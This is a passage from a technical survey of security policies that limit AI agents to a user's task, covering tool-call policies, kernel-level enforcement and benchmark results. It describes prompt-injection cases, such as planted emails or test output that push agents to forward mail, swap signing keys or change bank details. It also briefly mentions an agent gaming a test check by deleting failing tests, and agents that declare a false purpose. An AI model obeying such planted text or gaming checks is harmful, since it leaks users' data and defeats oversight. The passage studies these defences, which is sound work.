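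The evidence about security is thin. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email, which contained an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca allowed the forwarding in just one task, in which the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in urgent emails. Tsai and Bagdasarian call these results early and note that they made up the tasks and data.

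### Rules that use what the agent has found

Conseca fixes its rules at the start, so a rule cannot include a fact the agent discovers later. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model revise the policy while the agent works. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

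A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be satisfied, checks this. A revision that would add even one call needs approval.

Suppose a user tells the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list turns out to include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. Reading those emails and posting to Slack require new permissions, so somebody has to approve the revised policy. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name, and this change takes effect automatically. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the model may follow it and propose permission to send email. The solver detects the added permission, and the approver can refuse it.

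*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in tool results may lead Progent to loosen its policy. The solver keeps this from happening unnoticed. But Progent also has a setting that approves every addition automatically, and the objection is right under that setting.

Rules for single calls still have trouble with a request like "refund the person who sent me money last week". Before the agent has looked at the account, such a rule can allow payments but cannot say to whom. Sapien, which Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, published in October, lets a rule refer to the results of earlier steps. A simplified policy for the refund could be:

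`list_transactions@past . send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender), amount=PREDICATE(same_amount))`

The dot means "and then". `@past` saves the list of transactions, and the two predicates are short Python functions that compare the proposed payment with the saved list. The agent therefore cannot pay anyone until it has read the list, and then it can pay only a person and an amount that appear there. If two people sent money last week, the request does not make clear which one the user meant, and the policy may allow a payment to either.

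Some conditions depend on meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. To check these, Sapien can ask a language model a yes-or-no question. The answer can only add a restriction, so planted text that fools the model removes only that restriction. The rules about tools, order and recipients still apply.

### Policies that developers prepare

A model that writes policies at the last moment may write different ones each time. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model repeatedly write policies for the same functions, with its randomness setting at zero. On a scale where identical policies score 1, the average similarity was 0.76. The policies mostly had the same structure (0.91) but differed considerably in meaning (0.60).

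Their own system, CSAgent, moves the work to the time when programmers develop the software. For each function, the developers list the purposes a user might have and write conditions for each, with help from a language model. (The paper calls these purposes "user intents".) For deleting a file, part of the list might be:

| Purpose | Conditions for deletion |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
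| Remove a particular file | The user's request mentions the file, and the system does not depend on it |
| Tidy up many files | The files are duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

When a request arrives, a model selects the listed purposes that match it, and ordinary code checks the conditions. Such conditions could stop Maria's agent from deleting this year's test reports instead of last year's, a mistake that flow rules miss. CSAgent would still need to work out correctly which files her request covers.

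All users share the same policies, so developers can test a policy and fix it for everyone. But they have to think of the purposes in advance, which is much easier for deleting a file than for running whatever command a coding agent has just written.

### Attacks stopped, tasks completed and time

These are the main results for the three systems. Other researchers tested FIDES and FORGE on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. ASB also tests attacks on agents. AgentBench uses typed commands, AndroidWorld uses phone apps, and Toolathlon has long tasks across 32 applications.

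| System and benchmark | Attacks | Ordinary tasks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | Success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | About as many completed as before | 1.94 times slowdown, according to Gong and colleagues |
| Progent, ASB | Success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | About as many completed as before | |
| CSAgent, AgentDojo | Success fell from 47.2% to 2.0% | Completion during attacks fell from 53.8% to 35.5% | 48% longer |
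| CSAgent, AgentBench and AndroidWorld | 0.1% and 1.2% succeeded | Less than 5% lost | Less than 5% longer |
| Sapien, AgentDojo, four models | Policy left 4.8% to 6.8% possible | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 completed | 66–144 seconds per task, against 12–62 without a policy |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | Policy left 35.4% possible | Success rate within 4% of that without a policy | 679 seconds per task, against 548 |

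The attack figures measure different things. Those for Progent, and for CSAgent on AgentDojo, are counts of successful attacks on a working agent, which might have ignored some planted instructions even without a policy. Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker has full control of the agent, and check whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Gong and colleagues paired requests with mismatched actions on AgentBench and AndroidWorld, and counted how many CSAgent allowed. It allowed none after one round of repairs, but this should be expected because the same tests had exposed the faults that were repaired.

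CSAgent's losses on AgentDojo have two causes. It treated all web and email content as untrusted, although many of the tasks depend on it, and the evaluation ended each task at the first refusal. An agent that could ask the user or try again would probably do better.

Sapien is best compared with a plain list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. On AgentDojo, the list ruled out 83 to 87 per cent of attacks, because the attacker often needed a tool that the task did not. On Toolathlon, the researchers designed attacks that use the task's own tools and data, much as the wrongful upload in Maria's second task does. The list ruled out only 32 per cent of these attacks, and Sapien about 65 per cent. In 84 per cent of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien left possible, the harm lay in the meaning of some content, such as a false statement in a file that the agent had to write.

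Sapien also depends on narrow tools. A rule can check who receives a payment, but it cannot determine what an arbitrary Python program will do. The researchers therefore disabled Toolathlon's tool for running Python, although a coding agent could hardly work without such a tool.

### Different permissions for different sub-agents

A policy for the whole task has to allow everything that any part of the task needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) examines a system in which one agent coordinates, a second runs the tests, a third edits the code and a fourth checks the result. Suppose the test output contains a planted message that says a signing key has changed and asks the reader to replace it in a source file. The repair needs permission to edit source files, so a shared policy also gives that permission to the agent that runs the tests, which is the one that reads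 the message.

Their system, CapScope, gives each agent its own capabilities and keeps them in the harness, outside the text the model works from. Each capability Cap[e, φ] combines a type of effect *e* (read, write or execute) with a condition φ on the arguments, such as "the path lies under src/". Before any agent reads a file, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts what the whole task will need. The harness fixes this as the ceiling. When the coordinating agent delegates a step, the harness grants a capability Cap[e, φ′] only if the ceiling contains some Cap[e, φ] such that

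φ′(a) implies φ(a) for all arguments *a*

A sub-agent can therefore never receive more access than the ceiling allows, though it can receive less. The model still names a file in text and the harness looks up whether the agent may use it, so these permissions are not capabilities in the full sense of Hardy's solution.

The researchers tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. In each run, they planted an instruction in one of five places: the project's description, its instructions for agents, a skill file (a reusable prompt for agents), a comment in the code or the test output. They ran each combination of project and place three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs.

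| Rules | Planted action carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the planted actions looked like normal work on the project. Writing a policy for the task helped somewhat, and dividing it among the agents helped much more. Under CapScope the model still attempted the planted action in 34 runs, so the low number comes from the checks blocking the action, not from the model avoiding it.

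All three successful attacks came through the project's instructions for agents. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can allow more than its step requires, and that planted text can influence how the coordinating agent describes a step and which permissions it requests. CapScope failed seven repairs, two of them because the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the source. Agents that kept repeating refused actions accounted for much of the extra time. The test used one inexpensive model and small repairs, so larger projects could produce more mistakes in the ceiling.

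For Maria's second task, CapScope could let one agent run the tests and another upload the report. The report could still leak inventory records, just as it could with two separate processes. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality. They also state that a permitted test command can run project code, and that the check on the tool call does not cover the effects of that code.

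### A vocabulary for what is appropriate

Someone who writes a policy has to decide which details matter. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers a list. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from, and it describes each flow by five things:

- who sends the information;
- who receives it;
- whom it is about;
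- what type of information it is;
- on what terms it passes, which the theory calls the transmission principle.

Medical details are appropriate in a health app but violate the norms of a restaurant booking, even if the booking agent had permission to read the details.

In both of Maria's tasks, the inventory upload has the same sender, recipient and type of information, and it describes the same servers. Only the transmission principle differs, because Maria asked for the inventory to be published in task 1 but not in task 2. A policy language that records only recipients and data types therefore leaves out this difference.

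Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that researchers have mostly used the theory to test how often agents leak information, and that the defences that apply it at run time leave the judgement to a model. They propose turning the norms into checks outside the agent, with a function such as `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)` that runs on every message. This resembles information-flow control with the task as an additional input. They have published no measurements of the design so far, and somebody still has to write the norm for each task. The theory also covers only flows of information, so Tsai and Bagdasarian extend its idea to other actions, such as deletion.

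### When the policy misreads the request

A task policy moves the risk of error from the agent to the policy writer. A model that writes the policy may misunderstand Maria, just as the agent may. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the policy writer has the easier job because it translates one request, once, without reading anything a stranger wrote, while the agent has to make dozens of decisions as it reads such material.

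This works well against planted instructions but only partly against honest mistakes. In one of Sapien's failed tasks, the policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury". Users notice mistakes like this because the task fails. A policy that is too broad causes no trouble until an agent uses the extra permission, so users have no reason to report it to developers. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" also leads to a broad policy, even if the model understands it perfectly.

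Conseca's policies include written reasons, so a person can check them for such mistakes before the agent starts. CSAgent's developers can check for them once for all users. Neither system can protect a user who asks to delete the wrong file, because the deletion matches the request.

### When the task is in a text the agent has not read

Some requests describe the task only by reference to another document. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Their policy writer cannot determine which actions to allow for this request, because they deliberately withhold the email from it. Allowing every action would defeat the purpose of the policy, but the request can't be carried out if none are allowed.

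If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a web page, Sapien's first policy allows only fetching that page. Sapien then gives the page's text to the policy writer, which writes rules for the tasks it finds there. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's wishes, because the user has let the page specify the tasks, as if they had pasted its text into the request. But an attacker who can edit the page can simply add a task, with no need for a hidden instruction.

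The argument is convincing for a private to-do list, which only its owner can change. It is weaker for an email with a forged sender, or a shared page where strangers can comment, because the user did not mean to delegate anything to the forger or the strangers. The researchers account for this in their security tests by treating any part of a policy written from an attacker's text as permission for everything. Postponing the rules still limits the damage to requests that delegate in this way, because a web page cannot add permissions in an ordinary request.

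### When users approve without reading

Progent can let the user decide on additions to the policy, and CSAgent can ask the user about actions it would otherwise refuse. Such questions help only if people consider them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64 per cent did so often. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 per cent, and highest for using the internet or connected services, at 36 per cent. An upload to the code host is an action of this last type.

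Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This was more common among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents than among those who did not (70 against 43 per cent), even after the researchers accounted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny.

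The respondents were volunteers who described their own habits, and nearly two thirds of those who named a country lived in the United States, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The survey also cannot show that knowing about incidents makes anyone careless. A quick approval can be reasonable, for instance when an agent works on a disposable copy of a project.

One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. On AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of Progent's revisions needed approval. Mehta and Agarwal (2026) ran an agent at Microsoft for a year and report in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* that a person who approves every meaningful step is still operating the system manually. They reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect users to tire less quickly of policies that fit their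 task, but have not tested this. A user who approves a whole policy at the start has more to read at once than one who approves a single command.

### Inferred intent as a boundary

A system could avoid both the policy and the questions by having a model judge what the agent is trying to do with each action. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's design from the internet company Cloudflare, rejects this as a means of enforcement. An attacker who can plant text in what the agent reads can also influence the signs from which the judge infers the agent's intent, and could thereby persuade the judge to allow an action it should block.

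In this design, a person defines a template for each kind of task in advance. A nightly check of accounts, for example, may read three tables and post to one channel. When a task starts, the system calculates its ceiling

C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ S ∩ R

where T is what the template allows, U what the user may do, S what the agent service may do and R what the owners of the resources permit. During the task the permissions can only shrink, so Cₜ₊₁ ⊆ Cₜ. If the agent reads protected data, for instance, the system can remove all outside destinations before it hands the data over. More authority requires a new task.

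Silverlock does allow the use of inferred intent. Google's Beyond Zero uses a reasoning engine for each access decision, and a similar engine could refuse suspicious-looking actions within the ceiling. If an attacker fools it, the agent still gains no access beyond the ceiling. The yes-or-no questions in Sapien follow the same principle.

The objection is weaker against a model that infers the purpose only from the user's request, because the attacker cannot change that request. The model can still get the purpose wrong. A template written by a person reduces that risk, and it suits work that an organisation repeats every night. "Publish one named file" would make a good template for Maria's second task. But if she asks her agent to find out why a test fails, nobody can list the necessary files and commands in advance, so a template that lets the agent do the job will also allow much that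 the job does not need.

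## Enforcing task limits inside the operating system

A check on tool calls can miss what a script does after one permitted call starts it, because the script can act without making another tool call. Maria's task policy must let her agent run Python scripts for the tests, but a script could also send the inventory to the code host or start a background process that sends it an hour later. Sending the data and starting the process both require system calls, so a check in the kernel can stop them.

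Someone first has to translate Maria's request into terms a kernel can compare, such as files, programs, connections and the order of events. Several systems from 2026 attempt this, and they differ mainly in who does the translation and how much of the request it preserves.

### What projects ask of their coding agents

Zheng and colleagues designed ActPlane around the instruction files they had collected from 64 projects. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 were rules that told the agent to do something or refrain from it. The researchers sorted these rules by what a system would have to observe to enforce them:

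| What a check has to observe | Example | Share of the 1,361 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or style | Explain your reasoning before you change anything | 17% |
| The contents of files | Prefer one way of declaring variables | 38% |
| A single event | Never push to the main branch | 29% |
| The order of several events, or a flow of data | Run all the tests before committing | 16% |

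The researchers describe the rules in the last three groups, 83 per cent of the total, as observable by the system. But ActPlane does not inspect file contents, so it can enforce only the last two groups, which contain 607 rules (45 per cent).

Among rules about several events, 95 per cent depend on knowledge of the project or the current request, compared with 73.6 per cent of all observable rules. A fixed list supplied with the operating system would therefore miss most of the rules projects need. ActPlane has an agent write the rules, because the agent has already read the project and found which command runs its tests. In a trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 translated all 607 rules in 34 minutes, at about three cents each. Only two needed a second attempt to compile, although a rule that compiles can still misstate the project's requirement.

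### "Run tests before committing" as a kernel rule

An ActPlane rule names an operation, the processes it applies to and one of three effects. `notify` lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message, `block` refuses it in advance, and `kill` ends the process just after it. A rule against deleting files should therefore use `block`. For a project written in Python, the rule about tests might read:

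```
source AGENT = exec "agent"
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest before you commit."
```

The kernel labels the agent's process and passes the label on to every process it starts, much as information-flow systems do. It also remembers whether the condition after `unless` currently holds:

| What the agent does | Does the condition hold afterwards? |
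|---|---|
| Edits a Python file | No |
| Runs `pytest`, and a test fails | No, because the exit code is not 0 |
| Corrects the file and runs `pytest` again, successfully | Yes |
| Edits another Python file | No, because the successful run is now out of date |
| Runs a script that contains `git commit` | No, so the kernel kills `git` and the agent receives the reason |

A check on tool calls would miss that last step. But ActPlane, unlike the Tether system of Sistla and colleagues, does not undo what the script did before the commit.

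The rule identifies a test run by the program's name. Running `pytest --version`, which prints a version number and runs no tests, would satisfy the condition. Running the tests with `python -m pytest` might not, because the program that starts is then `python`. An agent could also delete a failing test and run the rest. The project's purpose is to avoid committing broken code, but the kernel enforces only an order of events that usually goes with working code. The rule is still useful because it catches an agent that forgot to run the tests.

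For Maria's second task, someone could load a rule that blocks network connections from any process that has read the inventory, and leave the rule out for her first task. Her purpose then determines whether the rule is loaded, but the kernel enforces it without any record of that purpose. If the tests need the inventory, their report inherits the label and the rule blocks the upload, as in Tether. However, ActPlane's language lets whoever writes a rule name a trusted program that may remove a label, so a small filter could release only the number of passed tests. None of the 607 translated rules used this feature.

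### Rules the agent can add but not remove

ActPlane groups processes into policy domains. A domain consists of a process and its descendants, together with the rules that apply to them. A domain D inherits every rule of its parent and may add its own:

policy(D) = policy(parent of D) + local(D)

If Maria's agent starts a sub-agent to run the tests, it can forbid the sub-agent from writing outside a temporary folder, but it cannot exempt it from the ban on sending the inventory. The kernel checks each proposed addition and rejects any that would remove or weaken an inherited rule, even in less obvious ways, such as adding a label that would satisfy the rule's exception.

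An agent has no control over rules loaded before it starts, whether a person or another model wrote them. Rules that the agent writes during the run help only if it is trying to comply. An agent that is following a planted instruction might never write the rule that would stop it, so the ban on sending the inventory has to be loaded before the run. But rules written beforehand can't take into account what the agent later learns about the project.

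Zheng and colleagues exclude the compiler from the parts of the system that users must trust, arguing that its bugs weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too optimistic, because the compiler also translates the rules loaded beforehand.

### 190 replayed runs

To test ActPlane, the researchers chose 38 rules and had an agent write five short records of coding work for each. Two of the five obeyed the rule, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or an apparently harmless command that hid the forbidden action. The researchers replayed each record and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged whether the enforcement system had responded correctly.

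| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Permitted runs left alone, of 76 | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that judges each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Fixed patterns for tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, flow control on tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

A system that never intervened would score 40 per cent on this test, because 76 of the 190 runs were permitted. The three systems that check tool calls scored only slightly higher. Two thirds of the violations took indirect routes, which those systems cannot follow, but all the systems performed about equally well on direct violations. The size of ActPlane's lead therefore depends on how often real agents break rules through scripts, which the test was not designed to measure.

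When the agent received explanations for refusals, 97.7 per cent of the violations that ActPlane detected ended in what the judge considered a correct outcome, compared with 31.4 per cent without explanations. Part of this gap may come from `notify` rules, which do nothing if the agent receives no message. Those rules could also help explain why wrongful interventions rose from 1 to 18 when the messages were switched on.

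The 18 wrongful interventions were nearly a quarter of the permitted runs, a rate that would be very annoying in daily work. In 17 of them, the translated rule was too broad. Rules that were too narrow missed violations. When the translating model received the evidence from the 28 missed violations and revised its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them correctly. The researchers repeated only those 28 runs, so the result does not show whether the revised rules also interrupted more permitted work.

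An outcome can also count as correct when the kernel did not prevent the violation. The judge was instructed to count a visible warning as a success if it told the agent which rule it had broken, even if the agent never finished the task. This is sensible for rules about good practice, but a warning is much less useful if it arrives after a confidential file has been uploaded.

### A safety test and the cost in speed

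The researchers also ran ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that ask an agent to do something harmful, such as leak passwords or tamper with financial records. Before each run, GPT-5.5 read the task description and wrote rules against any dangerous actions it found. It wrote rules for 303 tasks and found nothing the kernel could observe in the other 58.

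Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the harmful operation in 78 of these (74 per cent). It missed harmful chat messages, harmful text in files, and changes inside services such as a database. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

In these tasks the request is dangerous, so the rules forbid part of what the user asked for, following a general idea of what no agent should do. Maria's second task needs rules that allow what she asked for but block a different upload that would be acceptable on another day. The 74 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would get such rules right.

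With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9 per cent and a Linux kernel build by 6.5 per cent. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4 per cent. No rule fired during these tests. Opening a file took 13.4 microseconds with 100 rules, up from 0.58, but users would hardly notice the delay because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

### Limits that a person confirms

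*ContractWarden* describes a system with a much smaller vocabulary and a person in charge of it. Maria keeps a list of the files and folders she wants to protect. For each task, every item on the list gets one of three settings:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` refuses attempts to open, create, shorten, rename or delete the item.
- `no_egress` lets processes use the item locally, but a process that has opened it can no longer use the network.

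A language model may propose the settings, and Maria confirms or changes each one. The system rejects a contract that leaves out an item or lists it twice. Once a contract passes this check, the system starts the task's process but holds it at a gate before any of the agent's code runs. A privileged program installs the contract in the kernel and reads it back, and the gate opens only if the installed copy fully matches the original. Without the gate, a fast script could read the inventory before its restrictions took effect.

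The network restriction spreads from a process to the processes it starts, to the files it writes, and to other processes that read those files or receive its data through a pipe. The kernel checks for the restriction when a process creates a connection and each time it sends data. Checking only at connection time would let a process connect first, then read the inventory and send it over the existing connection.

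Maria's choices would work out as follows:

| Task | Setting for the inventory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1: publish the inventory | `allow` | The agent can publish it |
| Task 2, if the tests do not need the inventory | `deny` | The agent cannot open it, and can publish the report |
| Task 2, if the tests need the inventory | `no_egress` | The tests run, but the agent cannot publish the report |

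In the last case, the report acquires the restriction from the tests that wrote it. The harness may also acquire it by reading the tests' output through a pipe, and could then no longer contact a model on a remote server. *ContractWarden* has no list of approved destinations and no way to lift the restriction during a task. Even if Maria removed the rule halfway through, processes that had already acquired the restriction would keep it.

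The researchers tested 19 properties, such as whether a restriction survives when a file is copied, 30 times each. All 570 runs gave the expected result. One of the 19 tests confirmed that a rule for a folder stops protecting files more than 31 levels below it. The results are good evidence that the kernel code does what its designers intended. However, the tests used prepared sequences of system calls instead of a working agent, so they do not show how much useful work an agent could do under a contract.

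The researchers also ran ActPlane through the same 19 properties once each. It passed nine fully and some others partly. Its failures included the case of a connection opened before the process read the protected file. The properties came from the goals of *ContractWarden*, so the comparison leaves out things only ActPlane can do, such as rules about the order of events. Both systems slowed programs that did almost nothing except open and read files:

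| Computer | Slowdown with ActPlane | Slowdown with *ContractWarden* |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | 33% to 61% | 12% to 13% |
| Physical machine | 137% to 179% | 36% to 62% |

These figures are far above the 1.9 to 8.4 per cent that Zheng and colleagues measured, because there was so little other work that the overhead made up more of the total time. The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it was much faster to begin with, so the same extra work took a larger share of the time.

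Maria expresses her judgement about purpose directly to this system, in three words she can understand, and the kernel enforces only those words. If she forgets to list a file or clicks `allow` by mistake, the kernel applies that mistake in every later check. The researchers say they would need user studies to find out how well people choose and how soon they tire of choosing.

### Precomputed permissions with an optional judge

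*AgentKernel* is a design that adds a model's judgement to kernel limits. All of an agent's calls to models, tools and stored memory have to pass through a layer that the agent cannot change. A tool call goes through four stages:

1. Fixed rules compare the call with the tool's declared needs and the agent's permissions. The developer, the operator and the current context each set a limit, and the agent gets only what all three allow: S = S(developer) ∩ S(operator) ∩ S(context).
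2. If the rules cannot settle an ambiguous or consequential call, a language model judges whether it fits the user's stated goal. The model may also ask a person.
3. A privileged program works out which files and network addresses the call may use. It loads this list into the kernel before the tool starts, and every process the tool starts inherits it.
4. Afterwards, software compares the recorded actions with the agent's stated plan. It reports missing or additional steps, including actions that the agent claims to have taken but did not.

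A separate list for each call is narrower than one list for the whole task. In task 2, separate lists would isolate the tests from the upload, just as running them in two processes does, so a faulty upload tool could not also send the inventory.

The paper's design might not stop an agent that asks the tool to upload the inventory. Only the second stage compares the call with Maria's request, and it runs only if the fixed rules pass the call on. They might not, because sending an ordinary project file to an approved host may not be unusual enough. The third stage would compute its list for that call, so the list could include the inventory. The paper's formula for the permitted system calls uses the tool call, the agent's maximum permissions, the tool's declaration and the labels on the data, but not Maria's request.

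As in Silverlock's design, an attacker who fools the model in *AgentKernel* still cannot get past the fixed limits. But because the model is optional, the design always enforces a list of effects and checks purpose only when the model is used. *AgentKernel* reports no measurements of speed or attacks stopped, and its security properties have no machine-checked proofs yet. These properties also depend on the agent having no other route to its tools, such as a password left in a settings file.

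### Replacing system calls with declared operations

*AgenticOS*, a design from the Chinese technology company Tencent, goes further by replacing the agent's general system calls with named operations such as `RunUnitTest` and `UploadArtifact`. The agent receives only the operations declared in its manifest, a structured description of the task's inputs, outputs, network destinations, tools, and the steps that need a person's approval.

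The system has four layers. The agent runs in an isolated "capsule". The "logic shutter" decides on its requests, a gateway carries them out, and a very small kernel keeps everything apart. In Maria's second task, a request to upload the test report would go through them like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the system receives a manifest. It declares that the agent may read the project's files, run the unit tests and upload the test report to one address on the code host.
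2. A build program called Weaver checks that the agent's code uses only declared operations. It then creates the capsule with entry points for those operations and no others.
3. The small kernel gives the capsule its own protected memory and processor time, and records a fingerprint of its initial state.
4. The agent calls `UploadArtifact` and includes the identifier of the matching permission in the manifest.
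5. The logic shutter checks the permission, the destination, the labels on the data, the remaining budget and any approval that the manifest requires.
6. The gateway opens the connection with Maria's password, which the agent never receives, and sends the report.
7. The system records the request and the decision in a log.

If a planted instruction makes the agent request an upload of the inventory, the logic shutter refuses because the manifest lists no such output. If the tests use the inventory, the report carries the inventory's label, and the manifest can require Maria's approval before labelled data leaves the computer. Asking her is better than refusing outright, because she can check that the report contains only a count of passed tests.

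These operations are closer to Maria's own terms than "write to a connection" is. A correct manifest summarizes her purpose well, but the logic shutter only compares a request with a list that someone prepared, so it enforces a wrong manifest too. *AgenticOS* is unclear about who writes the manifest. In the design description, the agent submits it before starting, but under the security assumptions, manifests come from a trusted management system. If the agent drafts its own manifest, someone else has to check the draft against Maria's request.

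### Where the manifest can fail

*AgenticOS* calls false declarations "intent drift". An agent could declare that it will analyse data while its code scans the network for weaknesses. No analysis can detect this in every program, because the problem is undecidable. The paper therefore suggests limiting risky agents to a restricted programming language, rejecting any code that Weaver can't analyse, and requiring human approval for serious effects. An agent that never declared network access could not scan the network. But an agent with a hidden purpose would pass all these checks if that purpose needed the same operations as the declared one.

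Permitted operations can also combine into a harmful one. In the paper's example, an agent fetches data, has a model summarise it, writes the summary to a document and uploads the document. Each step may be legitimate even though the chain leaks a secret. The proposed remedies are labels that follow the data, an analysis of possible chains before the run, and alarms for unusual behaviour. These would bring back two familiar problems, labels that spread too far and alarms that are mostly false.

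Existing software is a more immediate obstacle. Ordinary compilers and test programs rely on calls that the capsule lacks, so they cannot run inside it unmodified. The design moves these tools to the system's side and offers them as operations. But running a project's tests means running whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has just written. The system would have to confine that code too, or `RunUnitTest` would again allow general programs to run.

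Each operation may also require several switches between layers, which takes longer than an ordinary system call. *AgenticOS* suggests grouping requests together, but that can also add delays. Nobody has published measurements of the design, so its overhead and resistance to attack are unknown.

### A working test of kernel-held permissions

In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested a related idea on seL4, a small kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that certain versions of seL4 enforce their access rules correctly. A program on seL4 can reach only what it holds a capability for. Alhindi ran each agent in its own compartment and gave it a separate capability for each function it might call, such as reading a bank balance or sending money.

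The test ran 249 attacks from the banking and chat tasks in AgentDojo three times each, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. 48 per cent of the attacks succeeded when the agent held capabilities for every function, compared with 7 per cent when it held only those its task needed. In a harder version, a script took full control of the agent and tried everything the attacker needed. The kernel still stopped 73 per cent of the attacks that worked without limits.

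Every attack that succeeded under the limits used only functions that the user's task needed. About half of them sent money to the attacker during a task that involved paying a bill. The kernel had correctly confirmed that the agent was allowed to use the payment function, but a capability for it does not specify who should receive the money. Alhindi suggests adding checks on arguments or data flows in a separate trusted compartment.

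The capabilities also fit each task unusually well, because they came from AgentDojo's own solutions. Someone choosing capabilities before the work began would probably grant more. Without an attack, the limited agent completed 58 per cent of its tasks and the unlimited one 68 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the test could easily have missed a real drop in completion. The experiments ran on an emulated computer with a version of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, and Alhindi did not measure speed.

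The kernel's fixed list of connections can also be used to find dangerous combinations of powers before anything runs. Alhindi built a team of agents to pay a company's suppliers. One agent read email, and others checked invoices, approved payments and made them. No single agent had all three powers of reading strangers' text, reading private records and making changes. But tracing the permitted connections with a program showed that text from an email could reach agents with the other two powers.

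In 40 trials with a malicious email, the planted note reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and in seven trials that agent changed a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 trials, the note reached no agent and no bank details changed. The replacement works because paying an invoice requires only those four facts from the email. It would not work for summarising a customer's complaint, which requires the whole text.

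### Proposals for an agent operating system

Sharma and Shah propose a more general architecture in two papers. One of them, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), separates the model's reasoning from the policy that decides on actions and from the execution of those actions, so the model's output is only a proposal. The policy should refuse ambiguous cases by default. Sharma and Shah accept that some decisions may rest on a fallible classifier, in which case the system would reliably enforce any mistakes the classifier made.

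Their later paper, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, adds a way to attach the original request, its limits and an expiry date to each delegation between agents. An agent cannot pass on more authority than it received. For Maria, a sub-agent's upload would remain linked to the words "publish only the test report". The paper reports no benchmark results. It leaves enforcement to existing mechanisms such as seccomp, and other software would first have to translate the request into limits on files, processes and connections.
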